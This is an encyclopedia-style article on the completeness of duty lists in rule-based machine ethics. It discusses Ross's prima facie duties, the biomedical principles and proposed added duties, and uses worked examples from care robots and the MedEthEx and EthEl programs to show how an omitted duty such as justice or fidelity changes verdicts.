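# Completeness of moral principle sets in rule-based machine ethics

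## What it means for a list of duties to be complete

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable. It differs from the ethics of using machines, where the user is responsible for acting well. Anderson and Anderson argue in the essay collection *Machine Ethics* (2011) that autonomous machines need an ethics of their own, because people cannot supervise such a machine's every move without losing the benefit of having it.

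One way to give a machine ethics is to write down a list. A rule-based system selects or rejects actions by applying explicitly stated duties, rules or principles, and its principle set is the list of duties or principles it can take into account. An omitted duty is one that bears on some case the system will face but is not in its principle set.

Even a machine with a very narrow job can have several duties. Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a household robot that does little more than give reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, has her show the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of taking it, while a relative watches online. It also promises to tell her when her favourite programme comes on. In their view, the robot shows too little respect for the woman's autonomy, appears to breach her privacy, and makes a promise that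 may later conflict with something more important. A designer who had considered only her health would have omitted the duties to respect her autonomy, protect her privacy and keep promises.

### From principles to actions

Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, calls a machine an implicit ethical agent when its designers have built ethical considerations into it. His examples are a cash machine that must pay out the right amount and an aircraft device that warns pilots when they are near the ground. An explicit ethical agent has general principles and works out what they require in a given situation, including when they conflict. Moor's scheme also includes ethical impact agents, which are any machines whose actions do good or harm, and full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will as adult humans do. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows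 that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

*Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (Cave, Nyrup and colleagues, 2018) gives two medical examples. A machine that offers a patient insulin whenever blood sugar reaches a fixed level makes decisions with ethical consequences, but the ethical part of its work is trivial. A healthcare robot that has to infer when protecting a patient's health should outweigh respecting the patient's autonomy has a real ethical problem to solve. The designers of either machine can overlook something, but the healthcare robot has a list of duties that someone can read and check for omissions.

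Moor compared an explicit agent to a chess program. The agent needs a representation of the current situation, a set of possible actions, and a way to assess them. Systems that work from lists of duties often assess actions arithmetically. Each action gets a number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates the duty, and this row of numbers is the action's duty profile. The duty differential between two actions is the first action's score on a duty minus the second's. A decision principle then determines which action is preferable when the listed duties conflict.

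Some decision principles trade duties off, so that a large gain under one makes up for a small loss under another. Others rank duties in a lexical order, in which a higher duty always overrides a lower one, however much is at stake under the lower one. In Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, for example, a robot must obey human orders unless an order conflicts with the law against harming humans. Programmers can write the decision principle themselves or have a program learn it from cases that people have judged.

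A system's default is what it does when none of its rules settles the case. Doing nothing may look like a safe default, and some researchers would keep machines from acting on their own wherever experts disagree. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) object that deciding not to act has a moral dimension too.

### Two lists of duties

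The duties on these lists are mostly prima facie duties, which means that each one holds unless a stronger obligation overrides it. The British philosopher W. D. Ross introduced the term. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) imagines that he has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then finds that he could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He thinks he should break it. The promise still counts for something, because he would have to keep it if helping a stranger instead would only do the same amount of good. Ross apologised for the Latin phrase because it suggests a first impression that may prove false, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation.

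He proposed seven duties, without claiming that the list was complete:

- fidelity: keep promises, including implicit ones such as the understanding that one will not lie in conversation;
- reparation: make good the wrongs one has done;
- gratitude: return the services that others have done one;
- justice: prevent or upset a distribution of happiness that does not match people's merit;
- beneficence: improve the condition of others in virtue, intelligence or pleasure;
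- self-improvement: improve one's own virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence: do not injure others.

Ross thought some of these duties were generally weightier than others. Not harming people, for example, usually comes before doing them good. He gave no formula for deciding particular cases, and advised only studying the situation until one forms a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing. A programmer needs more than this advice, which is why Anderson and Anderson say that Ross's approach needs a decision principle.

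In medicine the best-known list is the one that Beauchamp and Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, have defended since 1979. They too treat every principle as prima facie binding, and they refuse to rank the four in advance. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, glosses them roughly as follows:

- respect for autonomy: respect and promote people's capacity to decide for themselves;
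- non-maleficence: do not harm others;
- beneficence: protect and promote the well-being of others;
- justice: share benefits and burdens fairly.

The two lists have different entries. Ross has none for autonomy, and Beauchamp and Childress have none for promises, though they add derivative rules of fidelity, veracity, privacy and confidentiality. Ross also treats the duty not to lie as derivative, because a lie breaks an implied promise and injures the person deceived. We also learn little from the number of entries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts only five of his duties as basic, with no separate places for justice and self-improvement. The Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics, put the avoidance of harm under beneficence, whereas Beauchamp and Childress made it a separate principle.

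A list of duties is complete if every relevant consideration can affect the score for at least one duty, so even a short list can be complete. For a machine, this depends on the programming as well as the philosophy. Ross could derive the duty not to lie from fidelity, but in practice a machine lacks that duty unless it is programmed to lower the fidelity score for a lie.

### Three senses of "complete"

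A system has list completeness when its principle set represents every morally relevant consideration in the domain. It has verdict completeness when it returns an answer, right or wrong, in every case it can face. Completeness on the training cases applies only to learned principles. A learned principle has it when it gives the approved answer in every positive example in its training set. Each positive example is a pair of actions with the preferable one marked.

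Susan Leigh Anderson, co-editor of *Machine Ethics*, advised against expecting an ethical theory to be complete at this stage, in the sense of giving a verdict on every dilemma, because machines work in specific, limited domains. The same reasoning applies to lists of duties to some extent, since a reminder robot needs no duty about allocating donor organs. But the pillbox video shows how much a narrow domain can contain, and Anderson and Anderson doubt that the designers of an eldercare robot could anticipate every situation it will meet.

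An invented example shows how the three senses can differ. Suppose a reminder robot has two duties, non-maleficence and beneficence. When an elderly woman skips a tablet, it can either tell her son or remind her again later. Each action is scored from −2 to +2 on each duty. The decision principle adds the two duty differentials, each of which is the score for telling the son minus the score for reminding her. If the total is above zero, the robot tells the son. Otherwise, it reminds her. One morning, telling the son would slightly reduce the risk of harm, and both actions would do her equal good. But the day before, the robot had promised her not to involve him.

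| Duty | Tell the son | Remind her again | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Beneficence | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Fidelity (not in the principle set) | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The two listed duties give a total of +1, so the robot tells the son. If fidelity were included at the same weight, the total would be −1 and the robot would keep its promise.

This robot has verdict completeness. Each differential can take nine values, from −4 to +4, which makes 81 possible combinations, and the rule gives an answer for all of them. The robot can also be complete on its training cases. Suppose the robot had promised nothing in three cases, with differentials of (+2, +1), (−1, 0) and (+1, −2), and a physician approved telling the son in the first and reminding the woman in the other two. The rule gives the same answers.

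The robot's output does not show that its list lacks a duty of fidelity. A morning with a promise and a morning without one both give the decision principle the same input, (+1, 0). Each of the 81 combinations covers nine different situations, one for each possible value of the fidelity differential, and the robot must act the same way in all nine. Adjusting the decision principle cannot separate them, because the information is lost before the principle applies. Detecting the missing duty requires an outside judgement, such as a pair of training cases with the same numbers but opposite approved answers.

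### What an omitted duty can change

Omitting a duty can reverse the verdict, as in the example, but often it changes nothing. If telling the son and reminding the woman score the same on fidelity, the differential for that duty is zero, so leaving it out does not affect the verdict. A designer who tests the robot only in such cases will not discover the omission.

An omission can also produce a false tie. Suppose both listed differentials are zero and the promise is the only morally relevant difference between the two actions. The robot's list then gives no reason to prefer either action, so the robot follows its default. Here the default is to remind the woman again, which keeps the promise only by luck, since the opposite default would break it.

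An incomplete list of duties can also produce the right verdict with the wrong justification. Suppose reminding the woman is slightly better for her health, so that the listed total is −1, and the unlisted promise also favours reminding her. The robot rightly reminds her, but it can cite only her health as a reason, even if the promise was a much stronger consideration. It would still pass a test that compared only verdicts. Susan Leigh Anderson considers this inability to justify the action properly a serious failing, because she holds that people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its behaviour by the principles it used. Moor also thought a robot's justifications were more informative than its agreement with human decisions, since humans often disagree.

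When a program learns its weights from cases, omitting one duty can distort the weights of the duties that remain on the list. Suppose the robot's rule is a weighted sum, *w*₁ times the non-maleficence differential plus *w*₂ times the beneficence differential, and the son is again informed only when the total is above zero. Suppose also that the morning of the promise is added to the physician's three training cases. The physician knows about the promise and approves reminding, but the program receives only the numbers (+1, 0) and the answer "remind", which requires *w*₁ to be zero or less. The earlier case (−1, 0), with the same answer, requires *w*₁ to be zero or more, so *w*₁ must be exactly zero. Any positive *w*₂ then fits all four cases. The learned rule is complete on its training cases, but it ignores harm altogether. Some weeks later the woman skips a drug that she cannot safely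 miss. The robot has made no promise this time, and the differentials are (+4, 0). The total is still zero, so the robot reminds her again later instead of informing her son, a wrong verdict that results from leaving out fidelity even though this case involves no promise.

### Other faults that look like omission

A robot may wrongly tell the son because its designers gave fidelity too little weight, even though they listed it as a duty. If fidelity has a tenth of the weight of the other duties, the promise contributes −0.2, the total is +0.8, and the robot calls the son. The designers can correct this by raising that weight, without adding a duty.

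The robot may instead have the facts wrong. If it kept no record of the promise, both actions score zero on fidelity and the total is +1, as it would be if the duty were missing. Adding duties to the list would not correct this error. Moor thought that computers' lack of common-sense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to robot ethics, and this lack is more a shortage of facts than of principles.

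Vague wording is harder to distinguish from omission. The designers may have listed fidelity without settling whether "this stays between us" is a promise. Ross's definition covers whatever "may fairly be called an implicit promise", which is too vague for a programmer to implement, though a human reader can apply it. "Justice" appears on both lists above, but Ross uses it to mean happiness in proportion to merit, while the biomedical principle concerns fair shares of benefits and burdens. Critics of Beauchamp and Childress have complained that principles this general cannot guide judgements about actions. Beauchamp and Childress reply that one has to specify a principle for the kind of case at hand and then balance it against the others.

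A designer can sometimes fill a gap in a list of duties by specifying an existing duty more fully. For example, the designer could extend non-maleficence to cover the distress that a broken promise causes, instead of listing fidelity as a separate duty. But if keeping and breaking a promise would do exactly the same amount of good, distress included, Ross thinks one should still keep it, whereas a robot that counts only the distress would rate the two options equally.

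## Ross's seven duties and the duties others have added

In *The Right and the Good*, Ross calls his list of seven duties "correct as far as it goes though not necessarily complete". He comes closest to claiming completeness a few pages later, where, after sorting the duties by their sources, he writes that these seem, in principle, to be all the ways prima facie duties arise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later allowed that new circumstances might lead people to recognise a new duty, and he seems to have expected more disputes about additions to the list than about cuts.

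### How Ross found the duties

Ross compares learning the general duties to learning arithmetic. A child finds that two matches and two more make four, then that the same holds for balls on a wire, and comes to see that two and two always make four. In the same way, someone sees that keeping one particular promise would be prima facie right, then another, and eventually that keeping a promise is prima facie right by its nature. Ross calls this principle self-evident, meaning that a mature person who attends to it needs no proof.

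Ross's evidence for his list is the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the chapter that contains the list, he writes that these convictions are to ethics what sense perceptions are to a natural science. He expects some of them to turn out to be mistaken, but he would drop one only if it conflicted with others that stood up better to reflection.

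This method supports each duty on the list better than it supports the claim that the list is complete. Reflection on promises can establish a duty of fidelity, but people are unlikely to notice an unnamed duty until they have met or imagined a case that depends on it. Even a complete list would not have made Ross certain about particular acts. Almost any act helps or harms many people in the long run, so he thought it might always be right or wrong in some respect unknown to the agent.

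### Why seven became five

After drawing up the list, Ross tried to shorten it, without assuming that he could. He asked himself why he was sure of each duty. His reason was in one case that he had made a promise and in another that he had done a wrong, and he saw no way to reduce either reason to the other.

Self-improvement was easier to reduce to a duty to produce good, because virtue and knowledge are equally good whoever has them. Pleasure is harder to fit, because people recognise a duty to please others but hardly ever a duty to please themselves. Ross explained that people pursue their own pleasure too eagerly for the thought of a duty to arise, and that doing one's duty so often means giving up pleasure that they come to see the two as opposed. He concluded, with some hesitation, that the duty covers one's own pleasure too, so beneficence and self-improvement have the same basis.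 He also regarded happiness in proportion to merit as a good in itself, alongside virtue, knowledge and pleasure, so the duty to produce good includes justice as well.

That leaves fidelity, reparation, gratitude, beneficence and non-maleficence, from which Ross derives many other duties. Citizens should obey the law, for example, partly out of gratitude for what their country has given them, partly because they have implicitly promised to by living there, and partly because the laws serve the general good. McNaughton (1996), in *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, points out that a compound duty like this can lose some of its parts. A very bad government does not serve the general good, so its citizens no longer have that reason to obey its laws.

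The shorter list doesn't reduce a programmer's work. Once beneficence absorbs justice and self-improvement, its score has to rise when someone gains virtue or knowledge and when happiness comes to match merit. A program could include all five of Ross's basic duties and still leave out three of the four goods he had in mind if its beneficence score measured only pleasure.

### Liberty and manner

The American philosopher Robert Audi has defended a longer list. He accepts Ross's two main claims, stated in *On Audi's Marriage of Ross and Kant*, that some moral truths are self-evident and that there are irreducibly many of them. In *The good in the right* (2004), Audi adds a duty to preserve and increase people's freedom and a duty to treat them respectfully. Respectfulness is a duty of manner, which concerns how one does something, whereas duties of matter prescribe what to do.

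Adding a duty to preserve freedom to Ross's list could change what a robot should do. Freedom is not among the goods that Ross's beneficence covers, so someone can lose freedom without losing anything his list counts as good. Suppose a care robot can lock the garden door at night or leave it unlocked. The man who lives there is of sound mind. He has not gone out at night for years and would not notice the lock, but locking the door would make a fall in the garden very slightly less likely. The robot has made him no promise, done him no wrong and received no favour from him. Ross's duties therefore favour locking the door by a small margin. With a duty to preserve freedom added, the robot should leave the door unlocked unless that duty has very little weight.

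A follower of Ross could answer that locking a man in injures him, which would bring the case under non-maleficence. Ross gives this answer some support in a later book, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that people have rights, or at least claims, not to be made means to the pleasure of others. But he bases non-maleficence on the duty not to bring upon others things that are bad in themselves, and the lock causes the man no pain and does not make him a worse person. Counting it as an injury requires adding loss of freedom to the list of things bad in themselves, which amounts to making Audi's addition.

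The case for a duty of manner begins with Ross's focus on acts. He held that we have a duty to do certain things whatever our motive, and chose the word "beneficence" over "benevolence" to make this clear. Yet two people can do the same thing from the same motive in very different ways. Suppose a hospital robot has to wash a sedated patient and can either draw the curtain or leave her in view of the corridor. The wash will do her the same good either way, she will never find out, and nobody who passes will think less of her. Both options score the same under Ross's duties, so the robot follows its default. Under a duty of manner, it should draw the curtain.

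A machine can use a duty about the manner of an action only if its possible actions include different ways of doing the same thing. If a robot can only wash a patient or not wash her, adding such a duty changes nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses other candidate duties. One is a duty of equity, which might give the worst off priority for scarce resources such as intensive-care beds, even when this does not produce the best outcome. Another comes from the philosopher David Phillips, who thinks a person has an extra reason to be concerned about a pain if it will be their own. Phillips would also remove non-maleficence from the list, because he finds it paradoxical that harming one person should be wrong when it would prevent the same harm to two others.

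### Tests for a new duty

Ross meant his list to contain only basic duties. As McNaughton explains, a critic can therefore object either that some entry derives from other duties or that a basic duty is missing. The arguments that he and Ross use suggest three tests for a proposed addition:

- It does not follow from the duties already on the list. Paying one's debts fails this test, because a debtor has explicitly or implicitly promised to repay, so every repayment is a case of fidelity. Obeying the law also fails, because gratitude, fidelity and beneficence together account for it.
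- It makes a difference in some case. The clearest cases are those in which the listed duties are evenly balanced and one action still seems better, as when keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal good.
- It is not merely a means to fulfilling another duty.

Ross had to defend fidelity against the ideal utilitarians, such as G. E. Moore, who held that one ought always to produce the most good and that pleasure is only one of several goods. On their view, the only reason to keep promises is that it is useful for people to be able to rely on them.

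Ross replies with a numerical example. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would give A 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would give 1,001 units to B, to whom one has promised nothing. Ross thinks one should keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. A utilitarian can agree about this case by counting the effects on mutual trust. If keeping the promise adds *x* units of good by strengthening trust, and breaking it removes *y* units by weakening trust, then keeping it produces 1,000 + *x* units and breaking it produces 1,001 − *y*, which may well be less.

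But the benefit to B could be larger, say 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. After subtracting *y* for the damage to trust, breaking the promise produces 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is *z* more than the 1,000 + *x* from keeping it. The utilitarian must then break the promise however small *z* is, and Ross denies that we think about promises this way. He also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Keeping it cannot increase public trust, but Ross thinks the duty remains.

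Some ideal utilitarians have answered that keeping a promise is good in itself, or that breaking one is bad in itself. This would protect their theory from Ross's numerical objection, but it makes little difference to completeness, because the list of goods would then have to cover promises. Leaving them off would lead to the same mistakes as leaving fidelity off the list of duties.

### A separate duty not to lie

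Veracity, the duty not to lie, is a good candidate for the tests because Ross left it off his list and derived it from fidelity and non-maleficence. The question is whether anything is wrong with a lie that neither breaks the implicit promise to speak truthfully nor injures anyone.

Such lies are possible on Ross's own account. McNaughton notes that habitual liars have, by their conduct, refused to be bound by the implicit promise to tell the truth and so released others from it. Suppose a neighbour who lies to everyone asks the reminder robot what the woman had for lunch. A false answer would amuse him just enough to make up for the trivial knowledge he would lose, and nothing else depends on the answer. Ross's duties favour neither answer, so a robot with only those duties would follow its default. If it should still tell the truth, veracity makes a difference in this case and does not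 follow from the listed duties.

On the third test, a defender of veracity can borrow what Ross says about promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that even a beneficial lie may be prima facie wrong, because it bypasses another person's will in an objectionable way. It also questions deriving veracity from fidelity. Ross says that when we feel bound by a promise, we think of keeping it as a source of pleasure or satisfaction to the promisee, but someone who owes a student an honest assessment of weak work need not think that honesty will please the student. Ross could reply that the truth produces knowledge, which is also a good, but this would not persuade anyone who thinks lying is wrong even when no good is at stake.

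McNaughton's example of the card game Cheat counts against a separate duty of veracity. Players have to lie, and there seems to be nothing at all wrong with a parent lying to the children during the game. Ross can explain this easily, since the game suspends the implicit promise to tell the truth and the lies do no harm. A separate duty of veracity would need a definition of lying that excludes such cases, perhaps one restricted to statements that the speaker invites others to believe.

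With that restriction, only people who object to lying to the neighbour need veracity as an extra duty. In a program that adds up scores, an unneeded duty could produce wrong verdicts. Suppose an ordinary lie scores −1 on non-maleficence, −1 on fidelity and +2 for the good it would do, while telling the truth scores zero on every duty. The two options tie at zero. If the designers add veracity and score the lie −1 on that too, its total falls to −1 and the program rejects it. This is a correction if veracity is a basic duty, but if Ross's derivation is right, the program has counted the same wrong twice.

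### An unconnected heap

The tests apply only to duties that someone has already proposed. They cannot show whether there is a further duty that nobody has thought of, which is one reason critics have wanted Ross's list to have more structure. A reader can spot a missing row in a multiplication table because its rows follow a pattern, but a shopping list with a forgotten item looks complete.

H. W. B. Joseph, one of the ideal utilitarians, complained in 1931 that our obligations are not "a heap of unrelated obligations". In McNaughton's version of the complaint, nothing explains why an unstructured list includes some duties and not others, so people who disagree about an entry can only report opposing intuitions. John Rawls later objected that such a theory is only "half a conception" without some account of how to weigh the principles. His objection concerns the decision principle more than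 the list, and a program that learned perfect weights for Ross's duties could still lack a duty that it needed.

Ross answered that his opponents were in no better position, since they had found their list of goods by the same method, direct reflection on what we really think. He valued loyalty to the facts over a "symmetrical architectonic". This is a fair reply to Moore, whose list of goods could also have a gap, but it doesn't show that either list is complete.

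McNaughton goes further and argues that Ross does have a system, because Ross explains many everyday duties with a few basic ones. People can still argue about whether a given duty, such as veracity, is basic. Euclid's geometry is a system even though it has five axioms instead of one, and McNaughton says the axioms make a system because together they cover the subject. The comparison shows that a theory with several basic principles can be systematic. But Ross's critics doubt that his duties cover all of morality, and Ross himself did not claim to know whether they do.

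McNaughton also considers whether anything connects the basic duties. Ross groups duties by whether they rest on one's own past acts, other people's past acts, the condition of others or one's own condition. This scheme has no place for non-maleficence, and its headings do not determine which duties belong under them. For example, other people's past kindnesses give rise to a duty of gratitude. Most people now think that their past injuries do not give rise to a duty of revenge, but the scheme does not explain why. McNaughton also looks at Ross's remark that duties rest on relations between people, such as creditor to debtor or friend to friend. Beneficence is the exception, because one can owe it to a stranger who is no more than a possible beneficiary.

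The remaining possibility is that a single deeper principle generates all the duties, and Audi looks to Immanuel Kant for one. Kant's formula of humanity forbids treating people merely as means and requires treating them as ends in themselves. In *Kantian Intuitionism as a Framework for the Justification of Moral Judgments*, Audi (2015) argues that Ross was too pessimistic about what Kantian ethics can offer, given a suitable interpretation of this formula. In an earlier paper that McNaughton quotes, Audi held that one can know a duty in two ways at once, by seeing on reflection that it holds and by inferring it from a theory. McNaughton accepts this but wonders whether duties that all follow from one principle would still be distinct.

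A principle of this sort would help find omissions. Someone who starts from the idea of treating people as ends will soon think of not deceiving them, leaving them free and respecting them, which are the additions already discussed. But the doubt about completeness then applies to the principle, because checking that it generates every duty requires comparing its results with convictions about particular cases, which were already Ross's evidence.

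### If there are no fixed duties

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, author of *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), has a more radical objection. He rejects Ross's assumption that if something counts in favour of an act once, it always does, even when other considerations outweigh it. In one of his examples, I have borrowed a book from you, which is normally a reason to return it to you, but then I learn that you stole it from the library. Dancy thinks I now have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a reason that the library's claim outweighs. On this view, called particularism, there is no finite list of features that always count for or always count against an act, so no list of duties could be complete in the way that Ross's might be.

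Ross met similar cases in the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts several from his critic W. A. Pickard-Cambridge, who thought that ideal utilitarianism explained them better. In one, a rich miser poses as a pauper and persuades a man to promise him money. When the man discovers the fraud, he seems to have no reason to pay. Ross replied that the promise was void because the miser had broken an implied contract between the two to tell each other the truth. In another, a man promises to replace a violin string for a friend, who then falls ill and can never play again. Ross said that promises have to be interpreted with some common sense, and that neither man would have understood this one to apply in such a case.

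Generalists, who think morality rests on principles, have two replies to particularism. One is to look for a more basic feature that always counts the same way. Lying doesn't count against an act in a game of Cheat, but Ross did not treat lying as basic, and the game gives us no reason to doubt that the more basic features, breaking promises and injuring people, always count against an act. The other reply is to write the condition into the principle. Ross does this with pleasure, which he counts as good only when it is innocent, so a torturer's enjoyment does not count in favour of torture. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that particularism does not follow even if Dancy is right that whether a feature counts for or against an act can vary between cases, because a principle can specify the conditions under which the feature counts.

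The dispute is then about whether the list of conditions ever ends. Suppose the woman got the robot to promise not to involve her son by falsely claiming that her doctor had told her to skip the tablet. Fidelity is on the robot's list, but a program that subtracts a point for every broken promise will give this one too much weight. The designers can add an exception for promises obtained by deception, but a particularist will expect them to need another exception later. A reminder robot makes only a few kinds of promise, so its designers might be able to list the exceptions that matter. There is much less reason to expect that anyone could do this for Ross's duties, which apply to all of human life.

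## Medical advice programs that leave out justice

Ross meant his list to cover all of human life. A list for one recurring question in medicine has less to cover, so a program confined to such a question should have a good chance of being complete. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes such a program, an advisor called MedEthEx. It handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a treatment recommended by a healthcare professional. The professional must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

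Anderson and colleagues took MedEthEx's duties from Beauchamp and Childress's four principles of biomedical ethics. They preferred these to Ross's seven duties because four are easier to manage, and because bioethicists agree about particular cases more often than other ethicists do. But MedEthEx uses only three of the four: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. The team hoped to add justice later, to see whether bioethicists agree about it enough for a program to learn from their verdicts.

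### Eighteen possible cases

Each action gets a score between −2 and +2 on each duty. On non-maleficence, −2 means the action will probably cause the patient severe but preventable harm, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. The beneficence scores depend similarly on the patient's quality of life. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the professional believes the decision is fully autonomous and +1 if not. For a decision to be fully autonomous, the patient must sufficiently understand the illness and the likely results of refusing treatment. The decision must also be free enough from outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and from internal constraints, such as pain or an irrational fear.

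The two actions mirror each other. If accepting a refusal exposes the patient to some harm (−1), trying again may prevent that harm (+1). Three facts are therefore enough to fix a case: whether the harm at stake is nil, moderate or severe, whether the benefit at stake is nil, moderate or great, and whether the decision is fully autonomous. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues gave the program the answers to four of them:

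1. A patient has an infection that will probably kill him without an antibiotic. He refuses it because of long-standing religious beliefs. The doctor should accept.
2. A patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a drug that would only ease some symptoms, because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept, since so little is at stake.
3. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The doctor should try again.
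4. A patient with a very large benign growth on his face refuses simple, safe surgery. The doctor believes that he refuses out of depression and that the operation could transform his life. The doctor should try again.

The team took these answers from its own ethicist and from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who had discussed similar cases in a book on making decisions for other people.

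### What the program learned

MedEthEx learned its decision principle by inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical conditions covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The four cases were the positive examples, and swapping the two actions in each produced four negative ones. The search starts from a rule so general that it makes every action preferable to every other, then tightens the rule only as much as needed to fit the examples.

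Let *N*, *B* and *A* be the duty differentials for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Under the learned rule, the first action is preferable to the second if at least one of these conditions holds:

- *A* ≥ 3
- *N* ≥ −1, *B* ≥ −3 and *A* ≥ −1
- *N* ≥ 1 and *A* ≥ −2
- *B* ≥ 3 and *A* ≥ −2

A professional should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate non-maleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson believe that nobody had stated this principle explicitly before.

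When the decision is fully autonomous, the autonomy differential in favour of accepting is 2 − (−1) = 3, so the first condition holds and the advice is always to accept. The nine cases in which the decision is not fully autonomous come out like this:

| Harm to the patient | No benefit lost | Some benefit lost | Great benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accept | Accept (case 2) | Try again (case 4) |
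| Some | Try again | Try again (case 3) | Try again |
| Severe | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The invented reminder robot in the first section added up its differentials, but Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights cannot express the relations between these duties. Two of their training cases show why. Suppose the duties have weights *n*, *b* and *a*, and the program accepts a refusal when the weighted differentials add up to more than zero. In case 1 the differentials for accepting are −4, −4 and +3, so accepting requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*). In case 3 they are −2, −2 and +2, so trying again requires *a* < *n* + *b*. If autonomy has any positive weight, the second requirement makes 4(*n* + *b*) greater than 3*a*, which contradicts the first. The learned rule avoids the contradiction by letting full autonomy override everything else.

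The rule also gave the answers that ethicists endorse in the other 14 cases, but 12 of those answers follow from the training cases if we assume that improving an action's scores can never make it less preferable. For example, if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should also accept one with less at stake, which settles eight of the cases. Only two answers went beyond the training cases. In both, a less than fully autonomous refusal exposes the patient to harm without any loss of benefit.

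### From the doctor to the reminder machine

Anderson and Anderson then put the same principle into EthEl, an eldercare system that reminds patients to take their medication and determines when a refusal is serious enough to warrant contacting an overseer. A doctor enters the time for the dose, the greatest harm missing it could do, the number of hours before that harm would occur, and the corresponding figures for the benefit. As the hours pass, the scores for reminding the patient rise and the scores for not reminding fall. EthEl reminds the patient once the principle makes reminding preferable. If the patient ignores the reminders, a similar comparison determines when to notify the overseer.

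The argument for reusing the principle is that both dilemmas involve the same duties, with notifying the overseer taking the place of trying again. But a doctor who tries again has another conversation with her patient, whereas a machine that notifies an overseer tells somebody else what the patient has done. Confidentiality hardly matters in the doctor's case but does in the machine's, and the principle has no score for it. The ethicists' answers were about persuading patients, so they don't settle how much weight confidentiality should have.

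Justice may also matter more in EthEl's job than in the doctor's. Suppose one nurse is the overseer for 30 patients, and two machines call her at the same time. Each has weighed the harm to its own patient against that patient's autonomy, and each is right to call by that standard. Neither can consider whether its call will keep her from someone who needs her more.

### A patient who endangers other people

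Anderson and Anderson also work through a milder version of the first training case. A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and he understands the consequences. The drug would probably prevent complications, but these are unlikely to be severe.

| Duty | Accept | Try again | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| Non-maleficence | −1 | +1 | −2 |
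| Beneficence | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The autonomy differential is 3, so the doctor should accept his decision. (Adding up the differentials would give −1 and the opposite advice.) According to Anderson and Anderson, medical ethicists would agree with the program's advice.

In an invented variation of this case, the infection is contagious, and the man lives with his daughter, whose cancer treatment has weakened her immune system. He will probably not infect her if he takes the antibiotic, but she may die if he doesn't. He knows this and still refuses the antibiotic.

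None of the numbers in the table change. Every score for harm or benefit measures an effect on the patient, and his own prospects are the same as before. MedEthEx would again advise the doctor to accept his decision as final. Yet trying again only means talking to him once more, which seems a small intrusion when his daughter's life is at risk. If he had not known that he was contagious, the doctor could have marked his decision as less than fully autonomous because he did not understand the consequences of refusing, and the program would have advised her to try again. Since he does know, she can't honestly mark it that way.

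The missing duty here may not be justice. The man's choice could be described as unfairly imposing a risk on his daughter, but it is more natural to say that she may come to harm, and non-maleficence is already on the list. The designers might therefore try to repair the program by counting harm to anyone under that duty. The non-maleficence differential in the daughter's case would then become −4, but the advice would still be to accept, because an autonomy differential of 3 is enough whatever the other scores are.

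Retraining wouldn't help either. Another man's refusal could be just as autonomous and lose him just as much benefit, but risk severe harm only to himself. The ethicists' answer in his case is to accept the refusal. With the wider definition of harm, both men have the same differentials, (+3, −4, −2), so no decision principle could lead the doctor to accept one refusal and challenge the other. The program needs a separate score for harm to other people. Anderson and Anderson recognise that such a conflict can call for a new duty, and they later built GenEth, a program that looks for these conflicts.

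Scarcity raises a question of justice in the usual biomedical sense. Suppose a patient refuses a drug because of a groundless rumour, and going without it would do him some harm. The program advises the doctor to try again to change his mind. But if the hospital has only one course of the drug left, and another patient wants it and needs it more, the doctor has a reason to accept the first patient's refusal. Because the program leaves out justice, it is too ready to challenge that refusal, the opposite of its mistake with the contagious man.

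The 14 correct answers could not have revealed either problem. They covered every remaining combination of the three scores, but the ethicists who supplied the verdicts were thinking of situations in which only the patient had anything to gain or lose. The contagious man's scores match one of the original 18 cases, so the program gives the answer already approved for that case. Anderson and colleagues suggest developing further cases to check the rule, which could expose the omission if somebody thinks of a patient who endangers others.

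### METHAD and the choice of a theory of justice

MedEthEx's omission of justice is easier to defend because the question it deals with seldom raises issues of justice. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, wanted a program for a much wider range of cases, including abortion, consent by minors, advance directives and the withdrawal of treatment. Their prototype, METHAD, advises on whether to carry out a medical intervention, and it too uses Beauchamp and Childress's principles without justice.

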